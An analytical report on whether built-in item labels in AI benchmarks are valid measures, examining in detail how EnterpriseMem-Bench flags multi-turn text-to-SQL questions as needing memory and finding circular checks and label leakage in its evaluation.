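# Benchmarks whose difficulty labels are fixed by construction: do they measure what they claim?

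## What a built-in label is and what it claims

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. The models in this report are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An item is one scored unit of a benchmark, such as a single question, one turn in a conversation or a whole task like repairing a program. Researchers often label items by features such as topic, difficulty or the ability an item calls on, and report scores for each label. If a model scores 90% on items labeled easy and 30% on items labeled hard, that finding depends on the labels as much as on the model's answers.

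Tummalapenta and Addanki (2026), in *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL*, open with an analyst who types "Show me Apple's revenue for 2022 and 2023" into a company's data assistant, reads the two figures, and then asks "Which year was higher?" The assistant has to turn each question into a query in SQL, the standard language of databases. The second question can't be understood alone because it leaves out the company, the quantity and the years. In their benchmark, EnterpriseMem-Bench, they flag questions of this kind as needing memory and leave opening questions unflagged. They set the flag while writing the question, so it is a built-in label, meaning a property that the procedure for making an item fixes before anyone tests a model on it.

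### Where labels come from

Authors can take a label from the way they built the item, from people's judgement, or from the failures of models.

Labeling by construction takes almost no extra work, because the script that generates the question can generate the label too. Other people can also reproduce the label. In *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles about structured argument, the task, the level, the rules for ranking arguments and a random seed together determine the item, so anyone with the same version of the code can regenerate it. In *Agentick* (2026), which tests agents on game-like tasks, "hard" is the name of a group of generator settings, such as a bigger grid or more doors to unlock. The label also stays the same as models improve, since a question like "Which year was higher?" will always lack a company name. But construction cannot guarantee how models will behave, and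 *ArgGYM* explicitly warns that a higher level number does not guarantee a harder item.

People are better at judging meaning. They can tell whether a follow-up question sounds natural, whether it is ambiguous, and whether a colleague would have to look back to answer it. But their ratings are slow to collect, and people are poor at judging which items are hard for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of items in six datasets from the results of thousands of models, then compared those estimates with school grades, expert ratings and other measures based on human ideas of difficulty. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. Even the number of reasoning steps, a seemingly objective measure, had a correlation with difficulty of 0.49 on the mathematics dataset GSM8K and −0.08 on another, MATH, where 1 would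 mean perfect agreement in ranking and 0 would mean none.

The remaining option is measured difficulty, or how often a stated set of models fails an item. It is the most direct measure of what is hard for models, and designers can use it to tune a benchmark. *NOLLI* (2026), a collection of English and Korean puzzles, adjusted its puzzle generator until one reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored within a target band on each of the easy, medium and hard tiers, with at least ten percentage points between neighbouring tiers. Its "hard" label therefore means hard for Gemini 3 Flash. Using more models reduces the dependence on any single one, but the failure rate still depends on how capable the chosen models are. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates model ability and item difficulty together for this reason.

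A benchmark can use several of these sources at once. *DeNovoSWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks, gives each task a difficulty score that combines the number of lines of code in its scope with ratings from two language models. Agents also attempted some of the tasks, and their pass rates provide a separate check on the score, since they should fall as the score rises if it is sound. A memory label can also come from model failures. In *ColaBench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, a solver attempts each task without the user's history, and the task counts as history-dependent if the answer misses a requirement because that history is absent. Tummalapenta and Addanki instead assigned the label from the question's wording. That is a reasonable place to start for a label like "requires memory", since the author knows exactly what the question leaves out, but it only provides knowledge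 about the text, while people want to draw conclusions about models.

### From a score to an ability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and that its score on a particular mathematics benchmark matters only as a sign of that ability. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with personality and intelligence, abstract properties that nobody can observe directly and that they call constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) treats it as a matter of degree that critical reasoning has to support, and explicitly rejects treating it as a box to tick.

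Researchers usually break construct validity into parts, and the Apple conversation can illustrate each. Face validity means that the test looks right, as when "Which year was higher?" seems to need the question before it. Content validity means that the items cover the ability, so a memory test made up of such follow-ups would fall short if no item required the model to recall a correction or a preference from twenty turns earlier. Convergent validity means that models that do well on the flagged questions also do well on other, validated tests of memory. Discriminant validity means that scores on the flagged questions do not simply track something else, such as skill at writing SQL. Criterion validity means that scores agree with an outside standard, such as how often analysts who use the assistant have to repeat themselves.

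A built-in label almost automatically has face validity, but that is the weakest part of validity. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares it to a statistical test that can only reject, because a measure that looks wrong is not valid, while one that looks right may or may not be. The other parts have to be checked against data, which can contradict the label. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is labelled "bias" and asks about ambiguous social situations. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. A model that answers "John" when the passage does not reveal who is strong may be relying on a stereotype,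 or it may just reason badly.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity belongs to the claim someone makes from a score, and that a score that cannot support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. High accuracy on flagged questions about company accounts is good evidence that a system can handle follow-up questions about company accounts, but much weaker evidence that it has a good memory. So it helps to spell out what an author might be claiming with the words "requires memory".

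### Four claims inside "requires memory"

Necessity is the claim that nobody can solve the item without the earlier information. Whether it holds depends on more than the item's wording. If the database held only Apple's figures, and revenue for only two years, a model could answer "Which year was higher?" with no memory at all. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the ability the item is meant to test. An item that comes late in a conversation also doesn't necessarily need the whole conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 follow-up messages that models had handled better with the assistant's earlier replies removed. Many of these messages contained enough instruction for a model to start from scratch. Necessity is also hard to prove. A stateless run, in which the model sees only the current item, can refute the claim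 if the model succeeds more often than chance would allow. Failure is weaker evidence, because another model may solve the item without the earlier information.

Sufficiency means that the item can be solved once the model has the earlier information. For the Apple question, that information is the company, the quantity and the two years. The natural check is an oracle run, in which the tester gives the model all the earlier information that the item's record lists as needed. If capable models still fail, something is wrong with the item. Its author may have listed too little information, or the reference answer may be wrong.

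Specificity is the claim that failures on the item come only from missing memory. Suppose the reference answer is the year alone and a model returns the year together with the revenue figure. A strict scoring rule counts that as an error, even though missing memory didn't cause it. An item can satisfy necessity and sufficiency and still produce such failures, which inflate any estimate of how much forgetting lowers performance.

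These three claims do not imply that a flagged item is harder than an unflagged one, though readers often add this as a fourth. Tummalapenta and Addanki note that a system that keeps the previous turn answers their example "trivially". Without that memory, the same question is hopeless, so its difficulty depends on what the model can see.

### The basic comparison

One small experiment bears on all four claims. It runs a model on a group of flagged items and a group of unflagged items, once without memory and once with it. The figures below are invented and assume 100 items in each group.

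| | Correct without memory | Correct with memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged "requires memory" | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Unflagged | 70% | 78% | 8 points |

The quantity of interest is the gain on flagged items minus the gain on unflagged ones:

(80 − 20) − (78 − 70) = 60 − 8 = 52 points.

The gain on unflagged items is subtracted because memory can help for reasons unrelated to the label. Earlier turns show the model which tables the database has and what format the answers take, which may help on any question. In the example, this general benefit is about 8 points, which leaves 52 points associated with the flag. If accuracy on the unflagged items had risen from 25% to 80%, the flagged gain would still be 60 points, but the difference would be only 5, and the flag would barely distinguish the items that memory helps more from those it helps less.

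The 20% cell bears on whether memory is necessary, since a model with no memory solved one flagged item in five, by luck or by a shortcut. The 80% cell bears on whether memory is sufficient, and the remaining 20% of items need an explanation other than forgetting. The flagged items look far harder than the unflagged ones in the first column and very slightly easier in the second.

Two things can distort the result. First, scores cannot exceed 100%, so unflagged items that start at 95% can gain at most 5 points, and the subtraction may remove too little. Second, "with memory" can mean several things. *M³Exam* (2026), a test of memory for conversations that include images, tested each model with only the relevant sessions and with the entire history. All four models did better with only the relevant sessions on all four measures. A tester who supplies the full transcript is therefore measuring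 the benefit of the earlier information minus the loss from having to find it in the transcript. The extra text may also lower scores on unflagged items. If it lowered them from 70% to 60% in the example, the difference would rise to 70 points, although the flagged items had gained no more than before.

### Circularity and label leakage

Even a large difference in results is not evidence for a label if the label's own definition, or the set-up of the test, guarantees it. Offering it as evidence is circular. The history-dependent tasks in *ColaBench* show how easily this could happen. A task gets that label because a solver without the history fell short on it. If somebody later ran the same solver without the history and presented its poor results as proof that the label was right, they would only be repeating the labelling procedure. Results from a different model would be better evidence.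 A label fixed by construction avoids this particular problem, because no model took part in setting it, but the design of a test can guarantee a result in other ways.

Label leakage happens when the system under test receives the label or the annotation behind it, or can infer the label from an item's wording or position. Suppose whoever wrote the Apple question records that it needs "company, quantity, both years", and the testing software passes that list to the assistant along with the question. The assistant no longer has to work out what is missing, so its score will overstate how well it would handle a question from a real analyst, who provides no such list.

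### How often authors offer evidence

The best count of current practice comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The study began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a language model, GPT-4o mini, left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked these by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a long questionnaire on what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors concluded.

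Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity. The bar was low, since authors only had to suggest that their design captured users' intentions better. 35.2% compared their results with those of benchmarks for similar abilities, which is a first step towards convergent validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 53.4% figure is only precise enough to support "about half", because reviewers often disagreed on the question behind it. When a second reviewer coded a random sample of 46 papers, the two reviewers agreed on that question 53.66% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.305 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

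Item labels are common in this literature. The reviewers recorded 322 benchmarks whose papers describe extra information about the items, such as topic or difficulty level, and 363 that report separate scores for subsets of items. The questionnaire had no entry for whether anyone had checked these labels against model behaviour.

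## How EnterpriseMem-Bench decides that a question needs memory

Each of the 1,400 questions in EnterpriseMem-Bench has a flag that marks whether it needs memory. Tummalapenta and Addanki, who work at JP Morgan Chase, used no language models to build the benchmark. The first author wrote the questions, the correct SQL queries and the flags as code, and a single Python script turns that code into the benchmark.

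### From databases to conversations

The questions concern three databases. One covers loans at a Czech bank and comes from BIRD, an earlier benchmark. Another holds annual figures that 20 large American companies filed with the US securities regulator. The third is Northwind, a sample database of sales orders. The Czech Technical University's *Northwind* page classes that database as synthetic and the company as fictitious, so the paper is wrong to describe all three as real data.

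The script first searches each database for profiles, which are combinations of values that a conversation could be about. For the company filings, a profile needs a company and a metric, such as revenue, with figures for at least two years. The script then inserts each profile into a template, a hand-written series of questions with gaps for names and years. The template also contains the correct SQL and the flags, so replacing Apple with Microsoft produces a new conversation with the same flags. The benchmark's flags are therefore copies of a much smaller number of decisions, and a mistake in one template would recur in every conversation made from it.

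Finally, the script checks that it has produced the intended number of conversations and turns, and stops if it hasn't. This check would catch a missing conversation but not a wrong flag.

The paper calls each conversation a session and sorts the sessions into three tiers by length.

| Tier | Sessions | Turns | Flagged turns | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single question | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0% |
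| 2: short conversation, four turns on average | 120 | 480 | 360 | 75% |
| 3: long conversation, nine or ten turns | 90 | 830 | 740 | 89% |
| All | 300 | 1,400 | 1,100 | 78.57% |

### What each turn records

Session SEC-2-001, a version of the Apple conversation, begins with "Show Apple revenue for 2022 and 2023." The `state_updates` field stores the four named values, or keys, that this question introduces: the company's ticker symbol (AAPL), the metric (revenue), the older year and the newer year. The question depends on nothing before it, so it has no flag.

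The user next asks, "Which year was higher?" A second field, `referenced_context_keys`, lists the keys a system needs to answer a turn, and here it contains all four. The user then says, "Now focus on the newer year. What was net income?" For this turn, the list contains only the ticker and the newer year, because the user specifies the metric in the question. Both follow-ups have the flag.

The paper calls the flag `requires_prior_context` in the templates and `memory_benefit_expected` in the description of a finished turn. The first name means that a question needs earlier context, while the second means that systems are expected to do better with memory, which could also be true of a question that doesn't strictly need it.

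Flagged turns also include a `fallback_sql` field, which contains the query that would be correct for the neighbouring session's company or customer. If a model's result matches that query's result, the model has probably mixed up two conversations. The field therefore helps separate this kind of failure from others.

### Two definitions of the flag

The paper's formal definition uses the two fields. Write K(t) for the keys listed as needed at turn t, and U(s) for the keys that turn s introduces. Turn t gets the flag if and only if

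K(t) is not empty, and K(t) ⊆ U(1) ∪ U(2) ∪ … ∪ U(t − 1).

In words, the turn needs at least one key, and earlier turns in the same session have supplied every key it needs.

The rule for writing the templates is instead based on the question's wording. The author flags a turn as needing memory if its question contains an expression that only an earlier turn can resolve, such as a pronoun ("them"), a pointing phrase ("that year"), or an ellipsis, where the speaker leaves out words that the listener can fill in.

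Both definitions flag the two Apple follow-ups, but they could easily disagree elsewhere. If the third question had been "What was Apple's net income in 2023?", the correct query would use the ticker and the newer year, both introduced in the first turn. If the question's author listed those two keys, the formal definition would flag it, but the authoring rule would not, because the question makes sense alone. People do ask such questions. For *SParC*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had 15 students write sequences of database questions. In one example, a request for a list of department names leads to "What is the average salary of all instructors in the Statistics department?" The follow-up uses part of the previous answer, but it names the department outright.

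Conversely, the authoring rule can flag a question as needing memory when the formal definition does not. After "Which year was higher?", a user might ask for net income in "that year", meaning the year the system just returned. The formal definition flags this question only if the author stored that year as a key.

Other questions can depend on the earlier conversation even though nothing in their wording shows it. "Show net income for 2023" is a complete sentence and could be about every company in the database, but in a conversation about Apple it probably means Apple. An author looking for pronouns and missing words could overlook it. Yu and colleagues found that many of the links between questions in their collection come "without explicit linguistic markers".

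The formal definition still depends on the author's judgement, which has moved from the flag to the hand-typed list of keys. Such lists can be wrong. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built conversations in which a user reveals a task's requirements one message at a time. A turn counts as underspecified until every requirement in a predefined set has appeared. Eight of the authors checked the 504 conversations and found a systematic defect. Some sets included requirements that merely confirmed a default, so the label would stay on "underspecified" after the user had said enough. They had a model shrink the faulty sets and dropped 81 conversations, leaving 423. Tummalapenta and Addanki report no similar check of their key lists.

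### The flag coincides with position

In the finished benchmark, none of the 300 first turns are flagged as memory-critical, and all 1,100 later turns are. One passage of the paper describes "most or all" later turns as memory-critical, but the totals show no exceptions. Anyone could reproduce the flags without reading the questions, by flagging every turn after the first.

The unflagged questions are all opening questions, with no earlier conversation for a system to remember, so the benchmark can't fairly compare how much memory helps flagged and unflagged questions. The paper calls the single-question sessions a control, but their questions are also opening questions. The benchmark lacks a third or fourth turn that stands alone, such as "Show Microsoft's cash for 2021" in the middle of a conversation about Apple. Such a turn would show how much the history helps or distracts a model for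 reasons unrelated to the flag.

Turns like this wouldn't be unnatural. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *How Far are We from Effective Context Modeling?*, classified 149 of the 781 follow-up questions in one part of *SParC* as independent of context. One of them, "Group people by their nationality", follows a request for each person's nationality. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of human-written conversations, likewise treats long conversations and questions that cannot stand alone as separate challenges.

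Adding some exceptions may not be enough, though. Kamiński and colleagues made 21% of their conversations fully specified early on, so that position alone would not determine the label. A turn's position relative to the length of its conversation still predicted the label with a score of 0.934, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so they also compared turns with the same number, such as third turns with other third turns. This comparison is impossible in EnterpriseMem-Bench, because all turns with a given number have the same flag.

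### Reasons and limits

Tummalapenta and Addanki fixed the flag during authoring to make the benchmark's structure "visible and auditable". A reader can compare a question with its list of keys and disagree with the flag. The flag also stays the same whichever model they test, and it lets them report accuracy separately for the turns where memory ought to matter. These are good reasons, but an audit requires the files, and Tummalapenta and Addanki are inconsistent about how readers can get them. In the abstract they announce a release, in an appendix they promise one upon publication, and in the conclusion they offer the material on request, "subject to institutional review".

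The EnterpriseMem-Bench paper acknowledges several limits. One person wrote all the templates and reference queries, and the fixed phrasing covers only a narrow range of what analysts actually type. The paper doesn't measure agreement between annotators, on the grounds that a programmatic benchmark has no annotators. This argument is weak for the flag that marks a question as needing memory, because someone still had to judge whether each template question could stand alone, and a second reader could have judged this independently. The paper's main defence is that every reference query runs on the source database and that the script shows every choice. Running a query can expose a faulty reference answer, but it can't show that a question needs an earlier turn.

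They also ran each combination of turn, model and memory condition only once, so they have no estimate of random variation. They argue that their main effects are too large for this to matter but advise caution about small differences.

### Five memory conditions

The experiment used five models: GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. Each model answered all 1,400 questions under five conditions, which makes 35,000 answers.

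| Condition | Recent turns shown | Similar past turns retrieved | Database hints | Values for the listed keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stateless) | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| B_wm5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 5 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

The system's working memory consists of the recent turns. Its episodic memory retrieves similar past turns, including ones from earlier sessions, so a question about Apple may bring back a similar one about Microsoft. Its semantic memory consists of hand-written hints about how the tables fit together. Comparing B with B_wm5 isolates the effect of a longer window, B_wm5 with C the effect of retrieval, and C with D the effect of the hints.

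The comparison between A and B is harder to interpret because they also differ in the last column. In every condition except A, the software reads the turn's `referenced_context_keys`, looks up their values in memory and adds them to the prompt. The model is instructed to treat these values as authoritative and use them exactly. For the third Apple question, the prompt would therefore include the ticker and the newer year.

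This is label leakage. The values appear to come from the author's own `state_updates`, which the software saves after each turn, so they could be correct even where the model had misread the earlier question. Tummalapenta and Addanki describe this as giving the model the same context in two forms. No condition supplies the conversation without the extracted values, or the values without the conversation, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the gain from A to B. *DuplexLedger* (2026), a memory test for spoken assistants, avoids this leakage by using its memory annotations only for scoring.

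The key list can also be misleading about how much memory a question needs. Session SEC-3-001 ends with "And total liabilities?" According to the paper, only a long enough window or effective retrieval can solve this question, because the company and the years come from eight turns earlier. But two turns before the question, the user asks for total assets "for those years". If the system handled that request correctly, its query already contains the company and both years, and working memory keeps the query, so a window of two turns should be enough.

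### How the benchmark scores an answer

Execution accuracy (EX%) is the percentage of turns that a model gets right. The tester runs the model's query and the reference query on the database, sorts the rows of both results and converts the values to text. The two results must then match exactly, so a turn counts as wrong even if they differ only in rounding. Each prompt includes instructions on the form of the answer, which should prevent some of these errors.

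The Memory Benefit Score compares a memory condition c with the stateless condition A at the same turn number t:

MBS_c(t) = EX%_c(t) − EX%_A(t).

If a model got 5% of second turns right in condition A and 80% in condition B, its score for B at turn 2 would be 75 points. The authors argue that this subtraction cancels out the basic difficulty of the questions, but it does so only in part. When stateless accuracy is close to zero, the score is nearly the same as accuracy with memory. A complicated query that models often get wrong will then lower the score, however well they remember the conversation.

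The authors expect a score of about zero at turn 1 and treat this as a check on the benchmark's design. For B and B_wm5, however, the set-up guarantees this score. The software clears working memory between sessions, so the first prompt contains no recent turns or stored values and is the same as in condition A. The score would be close to zero even if every flag in the benchmark were wrong.

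## What the benchmark's own results say about its flag

Tummalapenta and Addanki publish each model's accuracy at every turn number, both without memory (condition A) and with a window of two recent turns (condition B). They give no total for the flagged questions, but it follows from their figures because the unflagged questions are exactly the 300 first turns. Without memory, Opus 4.6 answered 214 of all 1,400 turns correctly (15.3%), including 201 of the first turns (67.0%). That leaves 13 correct answers on the 1,100 flagged turns, a rate of 1.2%.

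The table gives the same totals for all five models. The first-turn figures are as published. The flagged-turn figures are sums of the correct answers implied by the published percentages at each later turn.

| Model | First turns, no memory (published) | First turns, two-turn window (published) | Flagged turns, no memory (derived) | Flagged turns, two-turn window (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
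| Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 67.7% | 1.2% | 80.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 68.0% | 68.0% | 2.0% | 76.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 70.7% | 4.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.7% | 68.3% | 4.4% | 87.3% |

### Models rarely solve flagged questions without memory

The five models made 5,500 attempts at flagged questions without memory and got 175 right, or 3.2%. This is good evidence that the flagged questions need memory, because models without it would have found many of the answers if a database had held only one company or if the questions had contained more clues than their author realised. But the evidence is about the flagged questions as a group, and a few of them may not need memory.

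Accuracy is zero at turn 3 for all five models, but some models solved later turns. GPT-5.2 solved 12 of the 90 sixth turns (13.3%), and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini each solved 3 of the 20 tenth turns (15%). Of the 175 successes, 169 came on even-numbered turns.

The long Apple session suggests why. Its even-numbered turns are all questions about which year was higher, while its odd-numbered turns are requests for figures. A model that doesn't know which company the question is about can still write a query for the year with the highest revenue across all companies, and sometimes that will also be the right year for Apple. It is far less likely to get Apple's exact net income by chance. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes this weakness of execution accuracy in general terms. A query that omits a required filter for salaries above $50,000 still passes if everyone in the test database earns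 more than that.

Most of the 175 successes are therefore probably luck. A baseline that always guesses, for example by returning the most recent year, would show how many successes to expect from luck, but Tummalapenta and Addanki don't include one. Each of the five models solved exactly one of the 90 fifth turns, which may be more than luck. If they all solved the same one, its flag may be wrong. Results for individual questions would show whether they did.

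### Flagged questions are not harder

With a two-turn window, the models solved 76% to 90% of the flagged turns and 68% to 73% of the first turns. Every model did better on the flagged turns, by 8 to 19 points. So the "memory-critical" flag marks dependence on earlier turns, and treating it as a difficulty label would rank the two groups backwards for a system with memory.

The two groups contain different questions, and the gap between them depends heavily on the database, so the results also don't show that follow-up questions are easier. On the company filings, Sonnet 4.5 got about 99% of turns right with memory, so flagged and unflagged questions were about equally easy for it there, and it can have failed very few first turns. Nearly all of its 88 first-turn errors in condition B must have come from the loan and sales databases, where it failed more than 40% of the 180 first turns.

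It is unclear why strong models fail so many opening questions. All five score within six points of each other on first turns, even though they come from two companies and differ in size, which suggests a shared cause in the questions or the scoring. Under execution accuracy, a correct query can fail because its output has a different shape from the reference, as *Taming SQL Complexity* also notes. This explanation is only a possibility, because the prompts include instructions on the form of the answer, and confirming it would require reading the failed queries.

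The same doubt applies to specificity, the claim that failures on flagged questions come only from missing memory. With the two-turn window, Sonnet 4.6 got 52.4% of second turns right but 95.2% of third turns. A second turn needs only the turn before it, which the window always contains, so forgetting is a poor explanation for the lower score.

Two other comparisons also show that a score on memory-critical turns reflects a good deal besides memory. The three Claude models ran in condition B both with and without extended thinking, a setting that lets a model reason before it answers. With the same memory and questions, thinking raised accuracy by 5.7 points for Sonnet 4.5, 14.9 for Sonnet 4.6 and 18.9 for Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 also scored lower than the older Sonnet 4.5 when both had identical memory, by 17.2 points on the company filings but only 5.1 points on the bank loans.

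Failures without memory can have other causes too. In earlier runs without extended thinking, the Claude models often put explanatory text before the query, which the scoring rule counts as an error. Sonnet 4.5 did this in about 26% of stateless answers, Sonnet 4.6 in 38% and Opus 4.6 in 45%. Adding memory stopped it. Tummalapenta and Addanki attribute this to the earlier SQL-only answers in the window, which served as examples of the right format. Part of the apparent benefit of memory in those runs could therefore have come from seeing examples. Extended thinking cut the rates to 4.3%, 0% and 0%, so the figures in the table above are largely free of this problem.

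### Two checks that could not fail

Tummalapenta and Addanki find a Memory Benefit Score within one percentage point of zero at turn 1 and describe this as "validating benchmark construction". But conditions A and B give the model the same prompt at that turn, so the score could hardly have been different, and using it to support the benchmark's construction is circular.

The lack of unflagged later turns also weakens the basic comparison between the gains on flagged and unflagged items. For Opus 4.6 this gives

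(80.4 − 1.2) − (67.7 − 67.0) = 78.5 points.

First turns have no history, so the second bracket contains only noise. The 78.5 points therefore still include any general benefit of seeing earlier turns.

Each model answered the same 300 first-turn questions twice from the same information, so the first turns amount to a repeated run, the only one in the paper. The number of correct answers changed by 3 for Sonnet 4.5, 2 for Opus 4.6, 1 for GPT-5 mini, and 0 for the other two. If each answer had independently had a 70% chance of being correct, the two totals would typically have differed by about 11. The models probably got mostly the same questions right and wrong both times, which fits the idea that something about particular opening questions makes them fail.

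First turns may be unusually stable, however, because they name everything the model needs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran reasoning methods and models 30 times each and found that their scores overlapped enough for a single run of each to reverse a ranking. This makes one result in EnterpriseMem-Bench look suspicious. Extending the window from two turns to five lowered GPT-5 mini's overall accuracy from 83.2% to 75.8%, a loss of about 104 correct answers. The longer window adds nothing on the first three turns, since there are at most two earlier turns to show. If accuracy on those turns stayed the same, accuracy on the later ones fell by about 15 points. With only one run per condition, we can't tell whether three extra turns of history seriously confused GPT-5 mini or its results vary much more from run to run in long conversations.

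Another check has the same weakness as the one at turn 1. Tummalapenta and Addanki asked whether Sonnet 4.6 did badly on company filings because it mixed up neighbouring sessions. They compared its failed answers in condition B with the results of the `fallback_sql` queries, found no matches, and concluded that retrieval didn't cause the problem. But condition B doesn't retrieve anything from other sessions, and elsewhere they call working memory "structurally immune" to this kind of mistake.

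The paper reports the check only for condition B. It would have been informative in conditions C and D, which do retrieve turns from other sessions, and where Sonnet 4.6 trailed Sonnet 4.5 by 29.0 and 33.1 points. The reported count of 250 failures is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Sonnet 4.6 was about 82% accurate on the filings in condition B, so 250 failures would require nearly 1,400 questions about filings, which is the size of the whole benchmark.

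### Remembering and being told

The paper's largest result is the gain from condition A to condition B, which is 74 to 86 points on the flagged turns, depending on the model. Tummalapenta and Addanki attribute this gain to working memory and conclude that even a two-turn window is "mandatory, not optional" for systems of this kind.

The leak through `referenced_context_keys` affects every condition with memory but not condition A. A model that has only the conversation must notice that "Which year was higher?" is incomplete, work out that the user means Apple's revenue, and find the two years. If the prompt includes the author's values, the model only has to put them into a query. The measured gain therefore combines the effect of remembering the conversation with the effect of being told which parts to remember.

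Tummalapenta and Addanki did not run condition B without the lookup, which would show the model only the two recent turns. If accuracy stayed the same, the leak would be harmless, and if it fell, the drop would show how much the author's list contributed. Running this for all five models would add 7,000 answers to the 35,000 already collected. A second run, with the values but no conversation, would show whether the listed keys are enough by themselves.

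Giving a model the plain conversation is ordinary practice in this field. In *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) have models talk to a simulated user who sometimes takes back part of a request. The models see the conversation and the database structure. The study also breaks each query down into its requirements, such as a filter or a sort order, but uses this breakdown to check the conversations and score the answers. Sonnet 4.6 did best on conversations where the user changed their mind, getting both the original and the revised query right in 45.1% of them. This figure isn't comparable with Sonnet's 76.3% on flagged turns in EnterpriseMem-Bench, because the queries here are more complex and one error makes the whole conversation count as wrong.

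*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence on whether the lookup matters. The researchers split complete instructions, including requests for database queries, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93.0% of the time when it received the whole instruction at once, but only 46.0% when the same information arrived in pieces. All the pieces were still in the conversation at the end, so a model can have information in its history and still fail to use it.

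They then tried repeating the earlier pieces in every new message. Across four kinds of task, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1% to 65.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 50.4% to 61.8%. Restating everything once at the end produced larger gains of 17.5 and 16.1 points, though that version also gave the model one more attempt. In both cases, the models did better when given information again that was already in the conversation. The lookup in EnterpriseMem-Bench gives more help, because it picks out the relevant values as well as repeating them.

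The effect may be smaller in EnterpriseMem-Bench. Its users ask a new, answerable question at each turn, whereas the users in the experiment by Laban and colleagues spread a single request over many messages, and models often committed to a wrong answer before they had received all of it. The models in EnterpriseMem-Bench are also newer. When Laban's team later tested systems from GPT-5 onward, the average loss from splitting an instruction was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. It is quite possible that GPT-5.2 would do almost as well in condition B without the lookup, but the published results don't show this.

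Tummalapenta and Addanki have a strong reply in the size and uniformity of the stateless collapse. Five models from two companies made 1,050 attempts at third turns without memory and got none right. The same models got about 70% of first turns right, so they could clearly write SQL for these databases. The leak can't have caused the collapse, because condition A contains no leaked values, and random variation can't plausibly explain a drop from 70% to zero. The third questions come from a small set of templates, which limits the variety of the 1,050 attempts, but more templates of the same kind would hardly change the result.

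This reply does establish that almost all the flagged questions need information from earlier turns. It doesn't support the claim about working memory, because the collapse shows only that the models lacked something they needed. In condition B they got it in two forms at once, and either might have been enough.

The leak makes condition B more useful for a different purpose, which is checking whether the values the author listed as needed are sufficient. The prompt contains those values, so the condition resembles an oracle run, and success on 76% to 90% of flagged turns is reasonable evidence that they are. It isn't a clean test of the key lists, because a model could fill in a missing key from the conversation without anyone noticing.

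### The ninth turn does not need the first

The results also bear on the claim that the last question in the nine-turn Apple session, "And total liabilities?", needs a deep window or retrieval. If it does, condition B should fail on that question, because its window at turn 9 contains only turns 7 and 8.

With the two-turn window, the models still answered most turn 9 questions correctly. Accuracy at that turn across the 90 long sessions was 96.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, 83.3% for Sonnet 4.6, 81.1% for Opus 4.6 and 74.4% for GPT-5.2. These figures combine all three databases, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini each missed only 3 ninth turns, and at least 10 of the long sessions are about company filings. So both models answered most of the ninth questions about filings correctly without seeing turn 1.

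The information remains available through the intermediate turns because the window includes the system's saved queries. Every correct query from turn 3 onward has to contain Apple, 2022 and 2023, even when the user omits them, so the model can copy them from the queries just before. At turn 9, it has to change only the metric in the query from turn 7.

Researchers knew about this mechanism before large language models took over the task. Liu and colleagues (2020) compared context methods, including some that ignore all earlier questions and look only at the previous query, which they can do "no matter at which turn". Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *HIE-SQL* on the same idea. They assumed that if the third question in a conversation depends on the first, the second usually does too, so the latest query will already contain what the third question needs.

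In one of their examples, a user asks which cartoon aired first, then which aired last, then "What channel was it on?" and finally "What is the production code?" The last question has no pronoun and refers to a cartoon from two turns before. The query about the channel already identified the last cartoon to air, so the system only had to replace the channel with the production code. A rival system that worked from the wording of the questions returned the code of the cartoon that aired first.

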